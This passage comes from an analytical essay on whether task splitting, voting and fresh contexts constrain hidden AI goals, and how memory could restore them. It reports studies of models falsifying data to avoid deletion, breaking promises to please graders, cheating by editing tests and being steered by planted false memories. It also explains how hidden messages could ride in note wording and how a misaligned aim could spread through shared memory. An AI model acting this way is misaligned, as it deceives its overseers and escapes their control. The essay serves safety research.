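2. The call returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness discards the answer if it is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. Any answer that survives counts as a vote. The harness keeps asking new copies of the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
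5. The harness makes the winning move and sends the new position to the next call.

The strategy is short. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Step 3 discards badly formatted answers, even though software could repair them, because Meyerson and colleagues found that long or malformed answers tended to come from a model that was already confused. In one such answer, the model misread the board, wondered whether the stacks were "not as we think", and reasoned in circles until it hit the token limit. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter answers.

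Voting takes care of most of the remaining errors. Let p be the probability that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Then

P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the fraction (1 − p)/p is one ninth, its cube is about 0.0014, and the right answer wins about 99.9% of the time. That would still leave some 1,400 mistakes over a million moves. Raising the required lead, k, to 8 would give the system about a 98% chance of finishing without a mistake. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a job a thousand times longer would need a lead only three votes larger.

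Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. If the model gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right, requiring a two-vote lead for each move (k = 2) should result in about one mistake over the whole puzzle. A three-vote lead (k = 3) reduces the chance of any mistake to about one in a thousand. They chose k = 3, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Asking for only one move per call keeps the voting affordable. Two answers support each other only if they match exactly, and long sequences of moves rarely do. By the cost formula in the paper, if a model gets 99% of moves right, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the job, and asking for 1,000 would make it more than ten thousand times as high. This is a commercial reason to use very short steps, but it also weakens as models improve. A model that made one error in 100,000 moves could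 make 1,000 moves per call at almost no extra cost.

### Why this might stop a hidden plan

Meyerson and colleagues argue that splitting important real-world work into steps this small could bring major safety benefits. Each model call would have a narrow view of the world and little influence over it, making it easier to sandbox, audit and control. Agents working independently on each step would be less able to collude. And because small models can handle most of the work, developers could avoid the harmful behaviour that can arise in more powerful ones.

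Suppose an insurer handled food-spoilage claims this way. The fraud call would receive a few fields about one claim and return "suspicious" or "not suspicious". It would have very little information to tell whether the claim was real or a test, or whether an earlier call had started something it could continue. At worst, it could help get one AUD 250 claim wrong, and only if enough other copies gave the same answer.

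A plan to do more damage than one bad step can would have to corrupt many steps, and each would be another chance to get caught. If a check catches 10% of bad steps and each catch is independent, a plan that needs 30 bad steps goes unnoticed about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power 30). Short, checked steps would therefore limit both the damage from each bad action and how long a series of them could continue. This approach doesn't require knowing whether the model has a hidden goal, which is useful while researchers have no reliable way to find out.

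Voting adds some protection. If a model sabotages 1% of its answers at random, then with k = 3 a sabotaged answer wins the vote at a given step about once in a million times. To get through the vote, the model would have to give the same bad answer most of the time at the same step. That consistency would also make the sabotage easier for a developer to reproduce, since sending the same input again should produce the same bad answer.

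Small models are probably the most underrated part of the argument. They reduce the first factor in the formula from Balesni and colleagues, the chance that a model is able to scheme. They can also save money. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using the small model GPT-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars on the full puzzle compared with the other proprietary models they considered. An insurer that used a small model for every step simple enough for one would both save money and reduce the risk. It would lose that protection if it later switched to a stronger model for convenience.

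### What voting does to a shared preference

When p is below one half, voting makes the right answer less likely to be chosen. Meyerson and colleagues state the formula for p above 0.5, but it also holds below that. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, (1 − p)/p is 1.5, its cube is about 3.4, and the right answer wins only about 23% of the time. Requiring a bigger lead lowers that chance further.

| Lead required (k) | Right answer wins if p = 0.9 | Right answer wins if p = 0.4 |
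|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.998% | 12% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 2% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer the system's answer. This works well against random slips, because two copies rarely make the same slip in the same place. But if training has left a model inclined to approve claims from one suburb, every copy has that inclination, and the vote will confirm it. Voting can also make this shared preference look like confidence, since a log would show three votes to none whether the answer was right or wrong.

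A low average error rate offers no assurance here, because p can differ from step to step. A model could be right 99.9% of the time overall and still be wrong nine times out of ten on one unusual kind of claim. For those claims, with k = 3, the right answer would win about once in 700 votes.

A harmless version of this turned up in the MAKER run. At move 10,241, many copies read one of the stacks from the wrong end. They mistook its top disk, number 2, for number 14 and moved disk 13 onto it. The system needed 18 votes to settle that move, far more than for any other. It was also lucky that the wrong votes were split. Each vote covers both the move and the resulting position, and the copies that chose the wrong move wrote down two different positions. When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing, so the system would probably have reached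 it anyway.

That move was the extreme case of a wider pattern. If the errors had been independent, no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle should have had both of their first two votes wrong. Many more did when long answers were allowed and bad formatting was repaired. Discarding those answers instead removed some of the shared errors, and Meyerson and colleagues think this may be critical to making the method work on long tasks. It helps because a confused model can give itself away with a long or badly formatted answer. A model acting on a hidden preference needn't be confused, and could return a short answer in perfect format.

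Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that errors might not be independent on other tasks, and suggest two kinds of remedy. One is to vary the prompt, by paraphrasing it or adding noise, so that no single wording causes every copy to make the same mistake. This would help with mistakes like the misread stack, but would do little about a preference that doesn't depend on wording, such as favouring a suburb that the call needs information about to do its task.

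Their other suggestion, using different models, is more promising for limiting hidden goals. The experiment used one model for every call, but they expect more general systems to assign different models to different roles, which they think would make errors less alike. Even then, several models would have to vote on the same step, because a model that handles the fraud step alone can't be outvoted.

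Suppose three models share the voting equally on a claim where one of them always gives the same wrong answer and the other two are right 99% of the time. The chance that a vote is right, p, is then 0.66. A bigger lead helps again, since the right answer wins about 88% of the time with a required lead of k = 3 votes and about 99.9% with k = 10. If two of the three models share the preference for the wrong answer, p falls to 0.33 and the right answer wins only about 11% of the time with k = 3. Mixing models therefore helps only if most of the votes come from models that don't share the preference, and nobody can assume this about models that learned from much of the same text. The teams that Pan and colleagues studied used several models for other reasons.

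### How far the Hanoi result carries over

In the main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had people supply the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from thinking of one. In most businesses, a person or a system also has to decide what the steps are, and an agent that does this sees much more of the task than one that moves a single disk. The planner in Nemo starts the workflow for a whole claim, and the manager in Ma and colleagues' harness defines every subtask. An agent with a bad aim could use that role to produce a series of steps that all look reasonable.

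Meyerson and colleagues have started to split this job as well. In a smaller experiment on multiplying large numbers, some calls proposed ways to break the problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the pieces. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and reached the 95% target for six-digit ones. They call the results promising and leave wider use to future work. Multiplication has a known procedure and one right answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether copies of a model would vote down a subtly bad plan for investigating a claim.

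The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps. Each call needs only the current position and the previous move to make the next move, however long the game has been going on. An insurance investigation is more like debugging, where each step depends on what somebody has already tried. Habryka could fairly say that the puzzle is a contrived task on which splitting was always going to do well. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems people can divide into steps this simple.

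Each answer was also exactly checkable. The given strategy allowed only one correct next move, so the harness could count votes by looking for identical answers, and the researchers could confirm that every answer was right. Two assessments of whether a claim looks fraudulent will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest having a language model judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but if that model shares the voters' preference, it could count a doubtful answer as agreement. A business could make the votes easy to count by restricting the answers to "suspicious" and "not suspicious", but it would still have no way to confirm most of the verdicts.

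The experiments also didn't include a misaligned model. They measured reliability, and the safety argument takes up one paragraph of the paper's discussion. The errors the paper examines look like confusion, and nothing in the setup gave any copy of GPT-4.1-mini a reason to prefer a wrong move.

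## The case that a goal learned in training survives any division of the work

Suppose training had given GPT-4.1-mini a reason to prefer a wrong move in the Hanoi puzzle. Each call would then have started with that preference already in place. Set out in premises, the argument is:

1. Every call to a model runs on the same weights.
2. Training can leave a disposition in the weights, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances.
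3. The disposition is therefore present in every call, however short the call is and however little information it receives.
4. So a fresh context removes the record of a plan, but not the tendency to form one.

The premise that every step runs on the same weights is true of any job that uses a single model, even when copies of that model vote. It is easier to challenge the argument by questioning whether training leaves the kind of goal that people worry about, or whether a tendency can do much without a record of earlier steps.

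### Goals that outlast the episode

Carlsmith sorts the goals a model might learn by whether they extend beyond the episode, which is the period over which training pushes the model to do well. This may differ from what engineers call an episode, such as one conversation. Suppose a lab trains a model on simulated insurance claims and scores each finished file. The episode is then the whole claim, even if the model makes forty calls while processing it. The model might learn the goal of scoring well on the current claim alone, which would make it what Carlsmith calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Or it might learn a goal that extends past the claim, such as raising the insurer's profits next year or increasing its own influence. A model with a longer-term goal could start scheming, because it could have a reason to score well now so that it can act later.

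Carlsmith describes two ways training could produce such a goal. A model might acquire it before it understands that it is in training, because pursuing a lasting goal happens to produce good scores. Or, once a model does understand its situation, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to raise its scores further. In 2023 Carlsmith's personal estimate of the chance of scheming was about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods on varied, long, real-world tasks. Carlsmith also gives reasons to worry less. One is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning, both to work out that good scores serve its distant goal and to watch for chances to defect, which may lower its performance.

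Goals that end with the episode can still be harmful. A model that wants only a high score could fake good behaviour to get it, or even try to escape human control, and Carlsmith thinks this is more of a concern when the episode is long. But such a goal gives the model no reason to wait for a better opportunity after the episode ends.

### How much work short-term goals can do

If goals that outlast the episode are the main danger, a lab could try not to train them, but Carlsmith expects strong pressure to do so because companies want AI that pursues aims like making the business as profitable as possible over a year. Safety training also teaches a model to care about distant consequences, since a lab wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb whether the bomb will go off tomorrow or in ten years.

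Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that AIs with short-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe. They could write papers under supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in code and test security. For harder work, Carlsmith relies on the difference between producing a good plan and recognising one. For example, someone might want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, without knowing how. An AI proposes the next step, the person rewards it if the step looks good, and the AI cares only about that reward. If the person can reliably recognise good steps, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that actually lead to the billion dollars, so the person reaches a long-term goal with help from an AI that has only short-term ones.

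Carlsmith suggests that an AI whose goals end with each step may be best thought of as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon. People hope to get something close to this by splitting a workflow into checked steps, but in an ordinary workflow only the context ends with each step.

Carlsmith lists several worries about the proposal:

- The tasks that matter most might be too hard for people to check.
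- Labs might not have enough control over training to produce a model with only short-term goals.
- Somebody could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.
- Training long-horizon models directly might simply work better.

The lack of control over training is the most damaging of these for task splitting, because a business can't make up for it by changing its workflow. Difficulty in checking is somewhat less alarming than it sounds. If the person in the example judges plans poorly, the AI will propose plans that look good and don't work, but it still has no reason to propose plans for a takeover.

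### Splitting in training and splitting in deployment

A business that divides its claims work decides how long each model call runs and what information it receives. The lab had already decided how long the training episodes were, and of these two decisions, only the lab's affects which goals the model learns. The leading labs now train heavily on long problems, so a model given short tasks at work has usually been trained on long ones. Splitting the work doesn't update the model's weights, so it can't undo what the model learned from the long tasks.

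A salesperson who has worked to annual targets for ten years still cares about the year's total when a manager assigns customers one at a time. The comparison with an AI model slightly overstates the case, because the salesperson remembers earlier customers, while a new call to the model starts with no memory of earlier steps.

Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming. Time pressure in training might also help, because a schemer's extra reasoning would slow it down. MAKER, the system that solved the Hanoi puzzle, discarded answers longer than 750 tokens, and a similar limit in training might push a model away from elaborate scheming. After training, the same limit can stop a model from reasoning its way to a plan within one call, but the model will still have the goal in the next call.

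Short episodes don't guarantee short-term goals either. A lab could describe a company's situation, ask for one decision, and score that decision by how much it would probably add to profits over the next year. Even if each episode lasted only a minute, the model would be practising how to pursue a year-long goal. A buyer who hears that a model learned from short tasks should also ask what the lab rewarded.

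Researchers have little direct evidence on how much the length of training tasks changes a model's goals. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, lists reinforcement learning on longer tasks among the trends whose effects it wants to understand (*Apollo Update May 2026*). It adds that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. The claim that long training tasks lead to long-term goals therefore still depends mainly on reasoning like Carlsmith's.

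### Evidence that training leaves a tendency

Better evidence supports the broader premise that training leaves a model with dispositions that appear in new contexts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model inclined to seek reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to observe directly because a model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

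The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
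3. They gave both copies the same task, without stating either preference in the prompt.
4. They measured how far the behaviour of the two copies differed, and whose preference it followed.

They did this at four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, using versions without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

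| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late version's 87% rate was close to its rate before it had learned from any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

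To test whether the later versions were just more obedient to authority in general, Højmark and colleagues used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies for each stage and set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law against each other in pairs. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more on average. In pairs without the grader, behaviour changed comparatively little.

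The most relevant detail for task splitting is that the model learned both the belief about the grader and the inclination to act on it in training, and neither was in the prompt. One of the tests with the clearest rise used short Python problems that the model answered in a single turn, which is about as short as a step can be. A fresh context therefore did not remove the tendency, and this is the strongest support so far for the claim that a disposition is present in every call.

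But it isn't evidence of a hidden long-term goal. Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether the model wanted approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Only a model that uses approval as a means to later power would be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because the same model might think about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the evidence of a rise during training came from one run.

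In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the tendency is absent or that the synthetic documents didn't work well, since they had to revise their own many times. Even so, the failed replication is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

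The effect also varied between two models that the non-profit Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

A tendency to please graders would also affect how checks work in a split workflow. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader, so a workflow that checks every step gives such a model a grader to please at every step. This helps if the check is good, which is essentially how Carlsmith's billion-dollar example works, but a poor check gives the model a reason to make each step merely look right. A short coding step that ends in a test also closely resembles the environments labs train models in, so splitting the work might bring out more grader-pleasing behaviour.

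### Why training might favour general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that if a lab makes training more varied without using more computing power, strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, will gain an advantage.

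Suppose a lab has enough computing power for a million practice attempts. With ten kinds of task, a model gets 100,000 attempts at each, which is plenty to learn the tricks specific to that kind. With 10,000 kinds, it gets only a hundred attempts at each. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader rewards can raise the model's score on all million attempts, so training has far more opportunities to reinforce that habit than any single trick.

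An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, quantifies this. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can become dominant by the end if training is varied enough. The relationship between the starting probability and the variety needed is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

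This complicates the advice to train on shorter tasks. A lab that cut its long training tasks into many small and varied ones might make goals beyond the episode less likely, as Carlsmith expects, but make reward-seeking more likely. Nobody seems to have measured the two effects together. The prediction also covers good general habits, such as careful arithmetic, which help in many environments too. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. With suitable training techniques, a model that wants what its developers want might score nearly as well.

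A model can also think about what happens after an episode without remembering earlier ones. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. For instance, it considered that a bad action could become more likely in future if training reinforced it. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training. The model was protecting goals that it seemed to believe its developers wanted. The finding shows that a model can reason past the end of its episode, but occasional remarks are weak evidence of a stable goal. They do point to a gap in the protection that splitting gives, because if a developer later trains the model on outputs from its split workflow, one call can influence later calls through the weights, without any notes or shared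 files.

### Evidence that behaviour depends on the prompt

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that much of the scheming that researchers can currently provoke doesn't come from a stable goal. Agents worked in four realistic settings where covert misbehaviour could help them avoid deletion, gain resources or protect their goals. Even under the strongest incentives, they almost never schemed. The exception was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which in 3 of 100 runs of a budget task recognised that the cheapest option was its own deletion and falsified the data it reported to the user.

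The researchers then added text to the prompt that encouraged the agent to be more independent and goal-directed. With text designed to provoke scheming, Gemini's rate in the budget task rose from 3% to 91%. With a passage from the prompt of a real product, the Comet web browser, it rose to 59%. Most of the passages they took from real products had little effect. They kept the Comet passage and changed other features of the setting, one at a time unless the table shows otherwise:

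| Change to the setting | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Remove the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Remove all tools | 63% |
| Threaten replacement instead of deletion | 3% |
| Make the agent's analysis one input among many | 7% |
| Set all the incentives to low | 1% |

A model's settled aim of avoiding deletion should not weaken when one tool is removed and return when the rest are removed too. Telling the agent that the user would read the spreadsheet later sometimes increased scheming, apparently because it drew attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. The researchers concluded that associations with words in the prompt explained the behaviour better than consistent strategy did. These results show behaviour that varied with prompts and settings, whereas Højmark and colleagues found a tendency that appeared across many coding tests with nothing in the prompt to suggest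 it.

A model's sensitivity to prompts comes from its weights, so a fresh call will have the same tendency to falsify data when the prompt encourages persistence and the stakes are high. Splitting the work can change whether those circumstances arise. The prompt for a call that looks up one storm need not mention that anyone might delete the model, and the call's answer is only one input to the claim. Judging by the table, both facts should lower the rate of falsification. But a developer who pastes the same instructions encouraging persistence into every call will recreate part of the trigger. And because removing one tool had such a different effect from removing all of them, a business can't assume that giving each step fewer tools makes falsification less likely.

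The low starting rates also don't rule out a more capable schemer, which might recognise that these opportunities weren't worth the risk. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. The agents in the budget experiments rarely mentioned suspecting a test, but a model can suspect one without writing it down.

### From a tendency to a plan

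Even if a model has a disposition in every call, that does not give it a plan. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" broadly enough to include a preference for a closing bracket after an opening one. A model can have thousands of such motivations and no long-term goal. A more worrying tendency leads to harm only if the model can recognise an opportunity from the few fields it receives in a call, and some harms also require it to know what other calls have done.

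Some goals need only one successful act. A model that wanted to weaken a company's software could add one flaw in one edit, and it wouldn't have to remember doing so. If each call has the same independent chance q of recognising such an opportunity and acting on it, then over n calls

P(at least one harmful act) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

An insurer that handles 10,000 claims with six calls each makes 60,000 calls. If q is one in 10,000, it should expect about six harmful acts, and at least one is almost certain. If narrower inputs make opportunities for harm so hard to recognise that q falls a hundredfold, the chance of even one harmful act falls to about 6%. So splitting can help against goals of this kind only by limiting the information and actions available to each call. Making the steps shorter without narrowing them adds calls and doesn't change q.

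A goal is harder to pursue if it needs several calls to give wrong answers on the same claim. Suppose a false claim gets through only if the coverage, weather and fraud calls are all wrong. If each is wrong on 1% of claims, independently of the others, all three will be wrong together on one claim in a million. But copies of the same model share their biases. If all three calls receive the location, a bias towards one suburb can make them all go wrong on the same claims. If the bias depends on something in the customer's history, which the weather call doesn't receive, it can't make all three go wrong together. Giving different calls different information is what protects the insurer here.

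Shared weights also help a hidden goal by weakening one reason to doubt scheming, which is that a model might not expect its goals to survive long enough for scheming to achieve them. Carlsmith worries that AIs may have such similar motivations by default that this objection matters less, and two calls to the same model are the clearest case. When a call is about to end, the model can expect the next call to have the same goals, so it has no need to protect the current one.

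A model's weights still don't carry a record of its actions from one step to the next. A model with the goal of moving money out of an insurer over several months would need information about which accounts existed, which employees had become suspicious and what it had already told them.

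## The case that memory and stored state restore the long horizon

A model trying to move money out of an insurer over several months could keep its records in a file, if the harness provided one. Many harnesses provide one because legitimate long jobs need records too. An agent that builds software over 50 sessions has to know which parts are finished, which fixes failed and what to do next.

### How a job continues after its context ends

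In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness for software projects that don't fit in one context. Two of the company's staff, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, explain how it works:

1. A first agent, the initializer, turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a list of features. Each feature has test steps and a flag that stays "false" until the feature passes. The agent also writes a progress file and a start-up script, and makes the first commit (saved version) of the code.
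2. Each later session begins with a fresh context. It reads the progress file, runs the script and checks that the application still works.
3. It picks exactly one unfinished feature, builds it and tries it out in a browser.
4. If the feature works, the session saves the code, changes the flag to "true" and updates the progress file.
5. The harness starts another session, and continues until every feature passes.

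Each session has a narrow task, a fresh context and a test at the end, but the project can last as long as it takes to complete the feature list. The list also gives the first agent, the initializer, lasting influence. Wilson said that the initializer could list hundreds of features, and that later sessions then had to carry out its mistaken design decisions. A bad goal in the list would pass to later sessions in the same way.

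A later Anthropic harness gives a harmless example of an aim passing from one agent to others through a file. In Anthropic's account, an engineer asked the harness for a retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor and a test mode. The request didn't mention AI, but the engineer had told the planning agent to look for chances to add AI features. The planner wrote a 16-feature specification that included an AI level designer, and the coding agent built AI features into the application. A third agent tested the result against criteria from the specification, so it had no reason to object to the AI features, and its check helped to enforce them.

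With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineers stopped assigning one feature at a time, and the model built coherently for about two hours without a break. They still kept the shared files, so developers may keep using stored state even after they stop splitting the work.

Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps a session log from which a new harness can resume after a crash. The log preserves more than a progress file, which contains only what an agent chose to write down. According to Anthropic, the model can also request any stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, even if those events are no longer in its context. If an insurer handled a claim in one such session and let every call read the log, the weather call would start with a fresh context but could still look up everything the coverage call had written.

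### Who can read and change each kind of state

Compaction lets the model influence what it will know later. In Claude Code, the harness prompts the model to summarise the conversation, and work continues from the summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic says the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops repetitive tool output. The summary can also omit instructions and other details that turn out to matter. Nobody can recover the original messages unless the harness stored them elsewhere.

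Anthropic's memory tool lets Claude create files outside its context and consult them in later sessions. When Claude played Pokémon, it drew maps and kept notes on which attacks worked against which opponents, although nobody had told it how to organise its memory. Anthropic writes that this kind of note-taking enables "long-horizon strategies that would be impossible" with the context window alone. Anthropic presents this as a benefit, but it is also the main premise of the argument that stored state restores the long horizon.

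Many assistants also keep short memories about a user, such as a preference or a current project, and retrieve them in later conversations. In some products the model decides what to store, and in others a separate program does this by monitoring the conversation. A product can retrieve memories by searching for ones similar to the user's question, having another model pick them, or putting every memory in the context.

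| Kind of state | Who writes it | Can the agent change it later? | What a later call receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress file and feature list | The agent | Yes | The files, at the start of each session |
| Session log | The harness | No, its actions only add events | The stretch that the model or harness selects |
| Compaction summary | The model | Yes, at the next compaction | The summary and a few recent files |
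| Memory file | The model | Yes | The files it opens |
| Retrieved memory | The model or a separate program | Depends on the product | The memories that the product selects |

Developers can read all five as ordinary text, provided they keep copies. For a hidden plan, they differ mainly in whether the agent can change the record. An agent that can rewrite its notes can delete the incriminating ones after using them, but an append-only log would still show the deletion. Anthropic's team wrote the feature list in JSON, a structured data format, partly because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text. But the format doesn't prevent an agent from overwriting the list, as Prabaker and Wilson's account makes clear.

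### How much can pass between steps

MAKER, the system that solved the Hanoi puzzle, passed very little information from one call to the next. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and their sizes fix the order on each peg, so there are 3^20 possible positions, or about 3.5 billion. Specifying one takes log2(3^20) ≈ 32 bits. The previous move, which MAKER also passed on, adds fewer than three bits. By comparison, English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a 1,000-word note carries about 5,000 bits.

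The difference in size is less important than it looks, because 32 bits would be enough to pass on a nine-digit bank account number. MAKER's protection comes from the fact that only one position is correct after each move, and software can check it exactly. A call that wanted to slip in an account number would have to return a wrong position. More generally,

room for a hidden message, in bits = log2(number of different outputs that would pass the check)

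If a step has only one acceptable output, that output can't carry hidden information. A fraud check that answers "suspicious" or "not suspicious" can carry one hidden bit if nobody can confirm the verdict. If a 1,000-word note has 100 places where either of two wordings would do, it has 2^100 acceptable versions and can carry 100 hidden bits, enough for three account numbers, without any change in its meaning.

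This is an upper limit, and a later call could use such a message only if it knew the code. But a plan might not need a code. "The customer prefers not to get phone calls about payment changes" is an ordinary note in an insurance file, but it would also stop an employee from making the call that would expose a theft. A reviewer could check whether the customer had said it, but no test can settle whether every sentence in a 1,000-word note is appropriate and there for a good reason.

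Anthropic's feature list records whether each feature passes, which is one bit that anyone can check by rerunning the test. It also contains progress notes in free text. How much a fresh context limits a plan therefore depends heavily on which kind of information the harness carries over.

### How a bad aim might spread through memory

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that memory could turn a model that schemes occasionally into one that schemes consistently. It focuses mainly on long-term memory, which persists across many tasks and perhaps for as long as the model is in use. A memory store shared by many copies of a model would count, and a large codebase or a company's chat workspace might, but notes for a single software project would not.

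In its example, a model sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a prominent note in a memory store that people can't read, to make later copies care more about the issue. Over time, the concern becomes strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data for future models.

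The argument has four steps:

1. In some unusual contexts, a model forms a long-term aim that its developers don't want.
2. Because the aim concerns the future, the model has a reason to influence later calls, and memory gives it a way to do so.
3. Later calls that read the note become more likely to adopt the aim and to write notes of their own.
4. Aims that concern only the present give a model no reason to write such notes, so the aims that spread will tend to be long-term ones that involve gaining influence.

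Memory could restore the long horizon even if training left no stable goal in the weights. A retrieved memory becomes part of the prompt, so a stored note might have the same effect as the browser passage that made Gemini 3 Pro falsify budget data far more often. The note could then expose every call that read it to the trigger, although the budget experiments didn't test memory. Redwood Research argues that memory could supply the consistency across interactions that Balesni and colleagues expected to come from the weights.

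Shared memory also lets a bad aim reach later calls. If about six of an insurer's 60,000 calls form a bad aim and the calls share no memory, each aim ends with its call. With one shared store, the first note carrying a bad aim would appear after about 10,000 calls on average, and the remaining 50,000 could read it. Whether the aim then spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to, on average, before someone deletes it. The notes multiply if that average is above one and die out if it is below one, as infections do.

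Tests before deployment might not reveal the problem, because the model would rarely or never scheme at that stage. Developers could give it an artificial memory store as large as a real one, but they would struggle to recreate months of notes leading to further notes. For similar reasons, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, object to assessing AI systems as frozen artefacts when their behaviour can adapt after release.

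This is an argument about what could happen. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative, says nobody has seen a clear example, and doesn't know what kind of memory the values would spread through. The fourth step follows only if the third holds, and researchers can measure how readily a model takes on an aim from a note.

### What happens after someone plants a false memory

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured something close to this, but in their study the aim came from an outsider, who planted a false memory about the user through a document or web page the assistant read. For example, the assistant might store a claim that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, then favour that brand in later conversations about shopping. By then the original page is no longer in the context, so only the stored memory can preserve the aim.

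How often the assistant stored the false memory varied widely. When the model controlled its own memory, the rate reached 99.8% for GPT-5.5. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 64.2% for memories meant to affect conversations and 6.5% for those meant to affect an agent's actions. Pulipaka and colleagues then tested separately what happened to memories already in the store, across six models:

| Later conversation | False memory retrieved | Assistant influenced by it, once retrieved |
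|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, related topic | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Ordinary chat, unrelated topic | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Agent task, related topic | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Agent task, unrelated topic | 13–18% | 6–17% |

A false memory can therefore stay inactive until a related topic comes up, and then the attack often succeeds. Measured from first exposure to final behaviour, it succeeded in 41% to 74% of related chats and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. For unrelated topics, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

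This is good evidence that stored state can carry an aim into a conversation that contains no other trace of it. But the models took the false memory for a real fact about the user and were trying to be helpful, not scheming. The outsider had also worked to make the memory easy to store and retrieve. The results don't show that a model would write such an entry for its own purposes.

If a model wrote such a memory entry itself, it would skip the stage at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually resisted, because writing to memory would be part of its job. Multiplying each model's rates for the other two stages suggests that the entry would affect roughly 56% to 85% of related agent tasks and only 1% or 2% of unrelated ones, if it worked as well as a planted one.

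The gap between related and unrelated topics gives narrow steps some protection. A false memory about a customer's bank details would seldom reach a call that looks up a storm, and would seldom affect it if it did. That protection is weaker if the product puts every memory in every context, as Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT does, or if thousands of steps concern the same topic. For an insurer, a false memory about one suburb would be relevant to every claim from that suburb.

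### Inspecting, resetting and limiting what agents store

Stored text has a large advantage over weights because people can read it. Prabaker and Wilson's team found faults in its harness mainly by reading records of what agents had done. With a complete log, an investigator can find the session in which an agent wrote a suspicious note and see what the agent had read beforehand.

Developers can also delete a memory store without retraining the model. In Redwood Research's scenario, deleting it is a strong remedy because the model was not badly misaligned before it accumulated memories. Deletion would do less against a goal in the weights, since the model could write the same notes again.

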